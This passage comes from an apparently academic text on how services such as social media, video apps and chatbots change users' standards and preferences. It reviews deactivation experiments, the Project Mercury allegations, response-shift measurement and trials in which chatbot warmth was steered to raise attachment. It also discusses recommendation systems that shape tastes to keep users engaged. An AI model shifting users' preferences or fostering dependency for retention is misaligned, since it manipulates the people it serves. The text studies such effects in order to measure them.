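When a service opens in some places before others, people still waiting for it can serve as the comparison group. Suppose the video service opens in one town in March and in another in September. Between February and August, satisfaction with evenings at home rises from 6.0 to 6.6 in the first town and from 6.2 to 6.3 in the second. The difference-in-differences estimate is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 points.

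The towns can start at different levels, but the method assumes that their averages would have changed by the same amount without the service. If a cinema opened in the first town in May, the estimate also includes the cinema's effect.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, applied this method to Facebook's early expansion. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004, spread to other American colleges in stages, and opened to the general public in September 2006. The researchers combined its arrival dates at 775 colleges with 17 waves of a national survey of student health. Facebook's arrival raised their index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. They equate this to a two-percentage-point rise in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25 per cent.

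The estimate would be wrong if Facebook had arrived first at colleges where mental health was about to get worse anyway. Braghieri and colleagues therefore allowed colleges that joined at different stages to follow different linear trends. They also compared students at the same college and in the same survey wave who had had access for different lengths of time. The harm grew with exposure over the two and a half years this comparison could cover.

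Facebook's arrival also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not about their use of other drugs, which matches what people posted on Facebook at the time. Beliefs are part of θ, so this is evidence that the service changed users' standards. The effects on mental health were larger among students who might compare themselves unfavourably with their peers, such as those living off campus. If those comparisons explain the decline in mental health, as Braghieri and colleagues think, the change in beliefs made students less content, which is the reverse of induced contentment.

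Students might also have become more willing to admit to mental illness, which would have raised the index without any change in their health. Braghieri and colleagues looked for signs of reduced stigma and ruled this explanation out. Among the students most susceptible to mental illness, reports of depression diagnoses, psychotherapy and antidepressant use also rose. How a person uses a rating scale affects these reports less than it affects answers about mood.

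Because Facebook reached whole colleges at once, the estimate includes its effects on students who did not join. This makes the estimate useful for studying Facebook's effect on a community, but it doesn't isolate the change in users. The service was also very different then and had no news feed, so the result provides little evidence about the effects of a modern ranking program.

### People who stop for payment

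In a withdrawal experiment, researchers recruit users who are willing to stop using the service for money and randomly choose which of them stop. The answers of those who stop can be used to estimate θ\*, the standards users would hold without the service, only if their standards return to θ\* before the experiment ends. Neither the payment nor the knowledge of being in an experiment should affect their answers.

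In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. These people spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views, and reported higher well-being.

After the experiment, participants who had spent a few weeks off Facebook continued to use it much less, although they were free to return. They also required less money to give it up. Economists often use that amount to measure the benefit of a free service. Because time away lowered it, Allcott and colleagues suggest that traditional measures may overstate the benefit.

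The break lowered the value people placed on Facebook, as we would expect if using it had made them value it more. But the break may instead have weakened a habit, or taught people that life without Facebook was better than they had feared. In the retention model above, habit is h and the best alternative is V(θ), so either change would reduce use without changing how much people liked Facebook. The main sample included only people who would accept $102 or less to leave Facebook for a month, so it excluded those who valued it most.

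For the 2025 paper, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran much larger experiments before the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who all spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27 per cent $150 to stay off for six weeks and paid everyone else $25 to stay off for the first week only. At the end, participants said how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

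The researchers combined the three answers into an index of emotional state. Staying off Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.016), but it missed the researchers' preset threshold after they adjusted for the study's many other outcomes. Psychological treatments in a review they cite improved well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, so the Facebook effect was about 22 per cent as large and the Instagram effect about 15 per cent.

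Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved more, by 0.111 standard deviations. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirmation.

People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total time on phone apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram replaced all their Instagram time with other apps. The experiment therefore mainly compares Facebook and Instagram with other services that use recommendation algorithms, such as TikTok and YouTube. If all these services lower people's patience in similar ways, switching between them for five weeks will not restore it.

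Meta, which owns Facebook, invited users to take part, but fewer than 0.2 per cent of them were in the main sample. Allcott and colleagues adjusted for differences in recorded characteristics, but users who ignored the invitation or wanted more money may react differently. The partnership with Meta let the researchers measure platform use directly, and the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and text.

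### Project Mercury

Meta ran its own withdrawal study, according to filings in a lawsuit by American school districts against Meta and other social media companies. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade journal, reports that Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on the 2020 study, code-named "Project Mercury". People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents in the filings. The school districts allege that after these unwelcome results, Meta stopped the research and did not publish the findings.

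Meta disputes this account. A spokesman said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). Andy Stone, Meta's communications director, wrote on social media that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it, and that this showed nothing about Facebook's actual effect. LegalReader, a legal news site, quotes him as saying that the study was a pilot designed to overcome such "expectation effects" and ended because it failed to do so.

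Some employees disagreed. Firstpost, an Indian news site, quotes one who wrote, "The Nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison." Morris, in *Allegations against Meta*, reports that another allegedly compared burying the research to tobacco companies keeping quiet about cigarettes. Meta says the allegations rely on cherry-picked quotations and asked the court to strike the documents behind them.

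Both sides could be partly right. Stopping may have led people to report less social comparison, while some of the improvement may have come from expecting to feel better. Without a published method and results, outsiders cannot tell how much. Allcott and colleagues later reduced the difference in expectations by paying the comparison group to leave for one week, so everyone knew they were in a deactivation study, though people who stayed away for six weeks could still expect a greater benefit. Researchers could also ask participants beforehand what they expect and check whether those who expect no benefit improve too.

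Users' expectations could also hide harm in a withdrawal study. If a service has convinced its users that it is good for them, they may expect to feel worse without it and then report feeling worse. The effect of that belief would appear in the study as a benefit of the service, even though the belief is part of the induced contentment.

### Users who would prefer that the product did not exist

In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) define a product market trap as a product that many people feel pressured to use because others use it, though they would prefer it did not exist. To test for such traps, they asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram under different conditions.

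The answers could have real consequences. When students named the payment they would need to leave by themselves, for example, they knew the researchers might later make a randomly chosen offer, but only to students whose answers implied they would accept it. This gave students a reason to state their true price. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) explain in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, an earlier version of the research, that a campus-wide deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students took part. On average, respondents put the chance of this happening for Instagram at about 45 per cent.

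Current users gave these average values in the 2026 account:

| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when the researchers also ask the other participants to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for all participants, including themselves, to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Users who would prefer all participants to leave | 60% | 46% |

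The first row, the traditional measure, makes both platforms look valuable, but the third row has the opposite sign. If life with no TikTok on campus is worth zero, using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 to the average user. Being the only one to give it up is worth −$79, which is $55 less. Users who stay therefore avoid a larger loss. In the retention model, other people's use lowers the value of the alternative, so retention can rise even if nobody likes the service more.

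Students who did not use the platforms were even keener to remove them. Of these, 83 per cent would pay something for a campus without TikTok and 56 per cent for one without Instagram. Many users, including 76 per cent of those on Instagram, named the fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. General dislike of technology does not explain the results, because only 5 per cent of respondents wanted a world without map apps.

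When Bursztyn and colleagues asked TikTok users directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33 per cent said yes, far fewer than the 60 per cent implied by the payments. For Instagram, 57 per cent said yes, compared with 46 per cent implied by the payments. The payments concerned a month on campus, while the direct question concerned the whole world. Both results suggest that a substantial share of users would rather do without the platform, but its size is uncertain, and students may not resemble other users.

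Group withdrawal can also change how much people value the alternatives. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared a proposed American ban on TikTok with a single user's deactivation. People valued other social apps much more highly when everyone had to leave TikTok together. An experiment that pays isolated users to leave therefore cannot show what life would be like if the service did not exist.

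### When users report being happier

The withdrawal experiments and the college rollout can detect a service that makes people feel worse while they keep using it. The campus experiment can detect users who know they would prefer to live without the product. But a user with induced contentment might report feeling better than non-users and pay to keep the service, and on these measures would look like someone the service had helped.

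Comparisons of happiness can go wrong, as in a hypothetical example where people rate two typical weeks of evenings out of ten. In one week, a subscriber fills the evenings with clips. In the other, a similar person without the service watches less and takes a language class.

| Who gives the score | Week without the service | Week with the service |
|---|---|---|
| Unexposed people | 6.5 | 5.5 |
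| Subscribers, if expectations have fallen | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| Subscribers, if tastes have changed | 5.0 | 7.2 |

Subscribers rate their own weeks at 7.2, and unexposed people rate theirs at 6.5. The service seems to add 0.7 points, but it has made subscribers' weeks one point worse by the standards they would hold without it.

A short withdrawal experiment would detect the problem only if expectations had fallen. Subscribers whose expectations had fallen would go from 7.2 to 8.2 when they stopped using the service. Subscribers whose tastes had changed would drop from 7.2 to 5.0, and the researchers would conclude that the service was worth 2.2 points to them.

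If people stayed away long enough for their old standards to return, both groups' scores would settle at 6.5, and subscribers would seem to have lost 0.7 points by leaving. The long experiment would not detect even the fallen expectations that the short one detected, because it would again compare scores based on different standards. Unexposed people who judged both weeks would rate the week without the service one point higher, whichever change had occurred in subscribers.

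### Unexposed people as judges

To use this comparison, researchers need unexposed people to judge users' lives as well as report on their own. None of the experiments described above included this step. An operator could do it as follows:

1. When more people want to join than the service can admit, choose at random who joins now and who waits a year.
2. At the end of the year, ask people in both groups to record a week of evenings, including what they watched and what else they did.
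3. Put the records into a common format without the names of people or services, and pair each subscriber's week with the week of someone still waiting.
4. Show the pairs in random order to other people from both groups, without saying who uses the service.
5. Ask the judges to score each week as if it were their own, and to explain which they would rather have had.

Let x₁ be the subscriber's week, x₀ the other week, and Y(x, θ) the score that a person with standards θ gives to a week. The preference for the subscriber's week is then

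J(θ) = Y(x₁, θ) − Y(x₀, θ)

In the example, J is −1.0 for unexposed judges. It is also −1.0 for subscribers whose expectations have fallen, because they score both weeks higher by the same amount. It is +2.2 for subscribers whose tastes have changed. The unexposed judges' preference shows whether subscribers' weeks are better by the standards subscribers would hold if they had not used the system, and the difference in J between judges and subscribers shows whether subscribers' tastes now differ from the judges'.

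Because each judge scores both weeks, generous scoring cancels out if it raises both scores equally. The test therefore avoids one weakness of the three-cohort design, which counts more generous scoring as user learning. Measuring how generous people have become, or how far their expectations have fallen, requires a separate analysis of the scores.

The comparison does not need many judges. If 60 per cent of unexposed judges and 40 per cent of subscribers preferred the week without the service, about 95 judges in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The operator would still need records from many people, because in a small set a few unusually dull weeks could decide the result.

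Both groups could also judge the same material, such as a long documentary and a set of clips, to show where their tastes differ. For an AI writing assistant, users and people who have not used it could both compare essays by people who had used it for a year with essays by people still waiting for access. If only the users preferred the users' essays, that would suggest their idea of good writing had changed.

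### How unexposed judges can be wrong

People who have not used the system may not understand what they are judging. Someone who has never watched a silent film may think a subscriber wasted a month watching them, because they don't know what the subscriber loves about them. Elster's farm labourer similarly lacked experience of city life before he moved there.

People without a service can also have adaptive preferences. Someone who has waited a year for access may have decided that the service is worthless because they couldn't have it. The malnourished women whom Nussbaum met might have seen little reason to petition for clean water before the government programme arrived. They would have badly misjudged the programme's value even though they had not been exposed to it.

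Judges may also react to a service's reputation or to its effect on them. Many students in the campus experiment would have paid to remove a platform they did not use, perhaps because they felt left out. A judge with that experience might give a lower rating to any week that seemed to involve the platform. Removing the platform's name helps, but judges can easily recognise it from a list of 90 short clips watched in one evening.

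A written record can also miss the value of an experience. It may show that two people watched the same comedy, but not that one was laughing with a friend and the other was too tired to turn it off. Users can describe what the evening was like, but their descriptions will reflect their current standards, and the judges may be able to tell from them which group the users belong to.

Operators can give judges more information and see whether their answers change. If a short introduction to silent film makes judges prefer the silent-film week, their first answer came partly from ignorance. If information has no effect but a year of use reverses their preference, it is more plausible that the service caused the change. However, some tastes take a year to learn, and giving judges that much experience makes them users.

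Former users can help because they have lived both with and without the system. However, they may have kept some tastes they acquired while using it, and they may have left because they disliked it. Agreement between former users and people randomly assigned to a waiting list would be stronger evidence than either group's opinion alone, because the two groups are likely to err in different ways. If informed people still disagree, whose standards should decide is a separate ethical question.

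### Universal exposure

Each of these comparisons becomes less reliable as more people use the service. Bursztyn and colleagues cite 5.24 billion active social media users worldwide in late 2025. People who still don't use the service are likely to be unusual, and most of them have friends, colleagues or relatives who do.

Non-users can pick up new standards from the people around them, as members of a holdout group can. If non-users picked up nine-tenths of a 1.7-point change among users, the two groups would differ by only 0.17 points. A 0.17-point change that did not spread would produce the same difference, so researchers cannot distinguish the two cases by comparing individuals. If the whole change spread, users and non-users would not differ.

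The people who design the test can also be affected. A survey writer used to short clips may not think to ask about patience with long films. An analyst may treat a 20-minute video as long because everyone around them does. Judges drawn from the same population will share these standards, so users and non-users may agree about which week is better even if both would have judged differently ten years earlier.

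Late adopters can partly substitute for people who do not use the system. If the operator chooses their joining dates at random, it can compare those who have just joined with those who join a year later. But late adopters do not represent all users. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that early adopters typically benefit from a platform, while more of those who join later do so because staying out has become a disadvantage. Late adopters have also lived among users for years, so the comparison can detect only the added effect of their own use.

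Age limits may create another group of non-users. Morris names Australia and Denmark among the countries that have moved to ban social media accounts for under-16s. Researchers could compare teenagers there with teenagers in countries without a ban, though children have often evaded existing age limits and the countries differ in many other ways.

Records made before exposure can preserve standards that nobody now holds. Braghieri and colleagues used a college survey that covered the years before and after Facebook's arrival, so students had already described their mental health by the time anyone wanted to study Facebook's effect on it. An operator could make a similar comparison by asking people before launch to rate a fixed set of films, essays or descriptions of a week and give their reasons, then asking later users to rate the same set.

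These records contain answers only to the questions that people thought to ask at the time, and words such as "long" or "boring" may change meaning. They also record θ₀, not θ\*, so they cannot show how far tastes would have changed without the system.

A reserved region would provide a current comparison group. The operator would choose some towns at random and delay the launch there for several years. Residents' friends in the same town would also lack the service, so fewer changes could spread from users than if the operator withheld it from scattered individuals. The towns would still change for other reasons, so their residents would be a better guide to θ\* than an old survey.

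Such an experiment needs many towns because people in the same town resemble one another. If m people answer in each town and the correlation between two residents' answers is ρ, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 200 answers per town and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 4.98, so detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 7,800 answers per group, from 39 towns, instead of 1,570. With 500 answers per town, each group still needs about 35 towns, and it needs at least 32 however many people answer in each.

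Residents of reserved towns would miss any real benefits, and some would find ways to get the service anyway. They could also use rival services that had changed people in the same way. Many people who left Facebook and Instagram, for example, moved to other apps. Withholding one company's product from the towns would then show only what that product added. To measure the effect of the whole category, the towns would have to go without the rival services too, and the operator would have to reserve the towns before any of those services arrived.

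## Asking the same people about their preferences over time

Researchers can record what people want before they start using a service, repeat the questions at intervals, and then ask whether people approve of how their answers have changed. Approval is the one condition for induced contentment that comparisons of ratings leave out. The main difficulty is that people answer by the standards they hold at the time. Health researchers have worked on this problem for decades, and their methods can partly correct for it. In the largest trial to follow chatbot users over several weeks, nearly a quarter of participants came to like the chatbot less but became sadder about losing it. None of the trials described here reports asking people both before and after how they would like a chatbot to behave.

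### The interviews

Before it opens in a new town, the video service could recruit 1,000 people who want to join and interview them as follows:

1. Ask what they want from their evenings and how much each thing matters to them. Ask for facts that would show they had become worse off, such as "I have given up my language class". Then ask which changes in themselves they would welcome and which they would regret.
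2. Randomly admit half of them now and put the other half on a waiting list for a year.
3. Repeat the questions to both groups every three months, without showing anyone their earlier answers.
4. At the end of the year, collect a final set of answers, and only then show each person the first set.
5. Ask whether they are glad of the change, and separately whether they accept how it came about.

People who see their old answers too early may repeat them to seem consistent. The interviewer asks for facts in step 1 because a fact is harder to reinterpret later. Someone may forget they ever cared about Spanish, but they can still say whether they go to the class.

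Step 5 needs two questions because a subscriber could love silent film and still object on learning that the program promoted it only to keep them watching. To answer the second question, the subscriber needs a record of what the service recommended. If the influence was covert, as in Colburn's account of adaptive preferences, they may only be guessing even with that record.

Together, the first and last interviews sort changes into four kinds:

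| | Glad of the change afterwards | Not glad of it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Would have welcomed it beforehand | A taste acquired through learning | A disappointment |
| Would not have welcomed it beforehand | Induced contentment, or a benefit they could not foresee | A regretted change, such as compulsive use |

### Scoring the present by earlier criteria

Cross-evaluation applies the criteria people gave at the start to the life they have now. Suppose subscribers named three criteria for a good evening, which were learning something, variety and ease. Let xᵢ be an evening's score out of ten on criterion i, and wᵢ the weight a person gives that criterion, with the weights adding up to 1. The overall score is

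S(x, w) = Σ wᵢxᵢ

The scores in this invented example come from diaries in which people record facts, such as time spent in class, the number of different activities and the minutes spent choosing what to do. A change in people's standards should therefore affect the scores very little.

| Criterion | Evenings before joining | Evenings a year later | Subscribers' weights before joining | Subscribers' weights a year later | Waiting list's weights a year later |
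|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 7 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Variety | 6 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Ease | 5 | 9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Subscribers' evenings improved from 6.1 to 7.4 when judged by the criteria they held at each time, but worsened from 6.1 to 5.1 when judged by their original criteria.

The original criteria are θ₀, but the waiting list provides an estimate of θ\*. By the waiting list's weights, the evenings before joining score 5.9 and the later ones 5.7, a fall of only 0.2 points. The rise of 1.3 consists of −0.2 from the evenings themselves, +1.7 from the change in standards that the service caused, and −0.2 from drift. Without the waiting list, the operator would have blamed the service for a fall of a whole point. The waiting list's weights are averages, so the calculation describes the group, not individual subscribers.

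### Response shift in health research

A patient whose health is getting worse may report the same quality of life as before, because they now judge it differently. Researchers call this response shift. According to *The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer*, the idea comes from education research in the 1970s. G. S. Howard and colleagues pointed out that researchers who use self-ratings assume each person's internal standard stays the same from one test to the next. If a course or treatment changes that standard, the difference between the two ratings partly reflects that change, so comparing them is invalid.

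Sprangers and Schwartz (1999) distinguish three forms of response shift in their model of quality of life:

- Recalibration is a change in the person's internal standard of measurement. An evening that a subscriber used to score 6 now gets an 8.
- Reprioritisation is a change in what matters to the person. Ease now counts for more than learning.
- Reconceptualisation is a change in what the person takes the question to be about. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* gives the example of patients who had never thought of physical symptoms as part of depression before treatment. A subscriber might similarly stop thinking of learning as part of a good evening at all.

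Recalibration is difficult to detect because, as *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* observes, a person rating their own life is their own standard. A laboratory, by contrast, can check a thermometer against one of known accuracy. The paper also revises the theory by treating recalibration as a possible cause of response shift, which it defines as the part of the observed change that a real change in the person's condition can't explain. Under this definition, researchers need some independent idea of how much the condition changed, which the diaries provide in the cross-evaluation.

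Patients' own accounts suggest where new standards come from. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 interview-based and mixed-method studies, links recalibration to comparisons with one's earlier health or with people in poorer health, and reprioritisation to illness or severe treatment forcing people to change their goals. Reprioritisation and reconceptualisation commonly occurred together, so a survey may not be able to separate them. Researchers in all 14 studies inferred response shift, but in ten they noted possible alternative explanations.

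Two methods in health research come close to asking people directly about their standards. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, a systematic review, describes studies that ask patients to rate both their actual and their ideal state at each interview, then test whether the average ideal has changed. Other studies ask patients how important each area of life is, and ask again later. The studies in the review that used ideal ratings did not report effect sizes or the information needed to calculate them, so they give little guidance on how far people's ideals usually move.

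Researchers can use a statistical approach that needs no extra questions, in which they predict each person's score from their known circumstances and look for a pattern in the errors over time. According to *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, this takes at least three interviews. If researchers use a subscriber's diary to predict a score of 6 each time, but the subscriber answers 5.5, then 6.1, then 6.8, the subscriber's standards may be changing. The same pattern would appear if the diary left out a real improvement, such as a new friend to watch films with.

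Most health researchers study response shift to correct for it and find out whether a treatment worked. An operator looking for induced contentment wants to know about the shift itself, so removing it from the data without reporting it would hide the finding.

### The then-test

In a then-test, people rate their present situation and, in the same interview, re-rate their past situation by their current standards. The difference between these two ratings is supposed to show the real change, because both use the same standards. The difference between the new and original ratings of the past is an estimate of how much their standards have changed.

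The following example uses the invented ratings from the start, where the video service lost one point between January and December by the standards users would otherwise hold:

| | Rating in January | Rating in December | January re-rated in December | Plain before-and-after difference | Then-test difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations have fallen | 6 | 7 | 8 | +1 | −1 |
| Tastes have changed | 6 | 7 | 5 | +1 | +2 |

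If expectations have fallen, the plain difference shows an improvement, while the then-test correctly shows a loss. If tastes have changed, the then-test is further from the truth than the plain difference, because it holds standards constant at θ₁ and subscribers are better off when judged by their new tastes. The then-test can therefore detect that people have become easier to please in general, but an operator who suspects a change in tastes should use cross-evaluation.

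The then-test also depends on memory. If r is the amount by which people misremember how good the past was, they report

Then-rating = Y(π₀, θ₁) + r

The interview measures only the sum. A subscriber who believes the service has improved may conclude that it must have been worse in January and rate January at 6.5 instead of 8. The then-test difference would be +0.5, and the loss would disappear.

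A holdout group can help estimate r. Its members have used the January version all year, so they would rate the past and the present the same if they remembered correctly. If they rate the present 6.0 but the past 5.2, r is −0.8. Suppose subscribers on the new version rate December at 7 and re-rate January at 7.2. Subtracting r from the second rating corrects it to 8.0, which changes the then-test difference from −0.2 to −1.0.

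This correction assumes that both groups misremember by the same amount. The holdout group probably remembers the January version better, because its members still see it every day. The operator could avoid relying on memory by showing all participants a recording of a January session, or by returning some of them to the old version in a reverse test.

### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a short description of an imaginary person or situation that every respondent rates on the same scale they use for their own situation. Because the description is the same for everyone, differences in how people rate it reflect differences in how they use the scale. King, Murray, Salomon and Tandon published the method in 2004. It addresses a problem that *An extended hierarchical ordered probit model robust to heteroskedastic vignette perceptions* illustrates with eyesight. Two people who see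 equally well can describe their vision differently because they draw the line between "good" and "fair" in different places.

Researchers have also used vignettes to correct ratings of services. *Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring vignettes* describes a questionnaire in which refugees rated their last visit to a doctor and then imaginary visits, including one where the patient waits for hours. Someone who calls that wait "moderate" probably also uses the word differently from other respondents when describing their own visit.

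The simplest correction records only where a person's own rating falls among the vignettes, rather than its numerical value. *Bonding, Bridging, and Linking Social Capital and Self-Rated Health among Chinese Adults* used two vignettes, which give five possible positions: below the worse vignette, level with it, between the two, level with the better one, or above it.

Suppose that in January a subscriber rates their own evenings at 6, the dull evening in one vignette at 3, and the pleasant evening in the other at 6. In December, they rate their own evenings at 7, the dull one at 5, and the pleasant one at 8. Their rating of their own evenings has risen by a point, but it used to equal their rating of the pleasant evening and is now below it.

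Both vignettes have gained two points, which could mean that the subscriber scores more generously or expects less of an evening. Adding an unrelated vignette, such as the wait at the doctor's, could help distinguish the two explanations. If its rating rises too, more generous scoring is the more likely explanation. If only the ratings of evenings rise, the subscriber probably expects less of them.

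The method assumes that people judge themselves and the vignettes by the same standards (response consistency) and that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level of the thing being measured (vignette equivalence). A change in taste breaks the second assumption. To the same person, a vignette about an evening with a long documentary may describe a good evening in January and a tedious one in December. Vignettes for measuring how people use the scale should therefore describe faults that nearly everyone dislikes, such as a film that keeps freezing.

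Tests of these assumptions have had mixed results. *Correcting bias in self-rated quality of life* reports a survey of 846 people in Sydney, in which 86 per cent of responses put three vignettes in the expected order, 12.6 per cent contained ties and 1.4 per cent were inconsistent. Checking the order is a fairly weak test, because people can agree on it and still disagree about how good each situation is. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* used a stricter test that compared ratings with objective measures of mobility and cognition among people aged 50 and over in eight countries. Both assumptions failed in comparisons between countries. In comparisons within a single country, vignette equivalence held in some countries, mainly in Africa, and failed in others, mainly in Asia.

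An operator comparing the same subscribers over a year avoids the differences between countries, but response consistency could still fail. *Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems* warns that conscientious people may judge their own health by a different standard from other people's. Subscribers might likewise call three hours of clips a wasted evening for the person in the vignette but a well-earned rest for themselves. Vignettes also make surveys longer and harder to answer, so Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) tried replacing the written descriptions with pictures in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*.

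### Chatbot trials lasting several weeks

Several research groups have randomly assigned people to use chatbots in different ways and questioned them repeatedly. These trials measured mood, loneliness, attachment and use much more thoroughly than they measured participants' standards.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI in which 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The four main outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. A companion report, *Investigating Affective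 Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), adds that participants received $100 for completing the study.

In the October 2025 revision of their paper, Fang and colleagues found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but lonelier people may have used it more. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have changed without one. The dependence scale measures attachment, but not what people expect of a chatbot or whether they would have welcomed becoming attached to it.

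*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared people who talked to Replika, a companion chatbot, with people who played word games. The 183 participants did one or the other for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days and answered surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. People who began with a stronger desire for company tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported that it had a greater effect on their relationships.

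The researchers repeatedly asked about this desire for company with items such as "I want or need someone to talk to right now". The answers describe a need at that moment, not a standard for judging the chatbot. Seeing the chatbot as human is a belief about it, so it belongs to θ. But participants could not describe that belief before they had used the chatbot, so there was no baseline for it.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and encouraged a relationship. They randomly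 assigned each participant to one version, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations.

Kirk and colleagues wanted to know whether people's desire to keep using the chatbot would diverge from how much they liked it, as happens in addiction. After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to about 4 points, as ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones.

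The main measure of wanting was how sad participants felt each week that their conversations were over. This sadness rose by an average of 1.92 points a week, and slightly faster with the warm versions, while participants felt less understood by the chatbot each week. So wanting and liking diverged with the warm versions, but only modestly. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and some may have been sorry that a paid study was ending. Both groups were paid, so payment can't explain why people with warm versions were about 6 points sadder than those with cold ones.

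Individuals followed different paths:

| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues describe the 23 per cent who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. The warm versions produced one extra case for every 23 people compared with the cold versions, or about 4.3 percentage points. Warm versions with emotional topics produced one extra case for every 11 people compared with cold versions with political topics. The main classification uses only the direction of each person's trend, so a slight fall in liking counts as much as a steep one.

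Kirk and colleagues also used a measure that does not depend on a rating scale. After a month of conversations, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them leave at once or spend some of their own time saying goodbye. Forty-four per cent said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in a separate study, where people had talked to the chatbot only once. The researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

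Falling liking with rising attachment would lower ratings while retention held up, which is nearly the reverse of induced contentment. The cold versions come closer to it, because they gained about 3.6 points over the month even though their style didn't change. Participants had come to judge them differently. This counts as ordinary habituation, since nobody was optimising the chatbot, but it shows that a month of use can raise ratings without an improvement in the service.

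The trial also measured wants and beliefs. After adjustment for initial answers, people who had used warm versions were 5.83 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future and 4.93 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. A single session had no significant effect on either answer a month later. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that repeated use changed parts of θ, but it does not show whether they approved of the change.

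Before the trial, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate their ideal AI assistant on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend. They describe asking this only at the start. Asking again after four weeks would have shown whether people given a warm chatbot came to want more warmth and people given a cold one came to want less.

### Effects of the questions themselves

Interviews can change the preferences they are meant to record. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review research showing that people often work out a preference when asked about it. For example, people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the figures are equivalent. Answers can also depend on whether people choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Even if an operator keeps the wording constant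 across interviews, the first interview may still affect the second.

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a week-long study, loneliness fell by 0.92 points a day among chatbot users and by 1.42 points a day in the control group. The paper attributes the control group's decline to the study's design, with its daily measurements. Without a control group, researchers could have credited the chatbot with the whole decline among its users. The chatbot still seems to have helped, since users were significantly less lonely after talking to it than the control group was on four of the seven days.

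To measure the effect of asking, the operator can choose at random who gets the first interview as well as who joins the service. Everyone then answers the final questions. Patience with long films, scored out of ten, might turn out like this:

| | First interview | No first interview |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the service | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Stayed on the waiting list | 6.2 | 6.0 |

The service reduced patience by 1.6 points among people with no first interview and by 1.2 points among those who had one. In this case, asking people what they cared about protected them a little, perhaps because it reminded them to notice changes in themselves, as users do in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model. Results from the interviewed panel would then underestimate the effect on ordinary subscribers, who aren't interviewed.

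### Approval by people who have changed

People who have adapted may approve of their adaptation. Kanwal and Tran propose, as one condition for acceptable influence, that a person should endorse the course of events by the preferences they hold at the end. Someone with induced contentment could easily meet this condition, because they would be judging the influence by standards it had changed.

Kanwal and Tran therefore add a limit on how far a system may move people's preferences from where they would be under a comparison policy. They define the distance at time t as

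Δ(t) = d(average θₜ with the system, average θₜ under the comparison policy)

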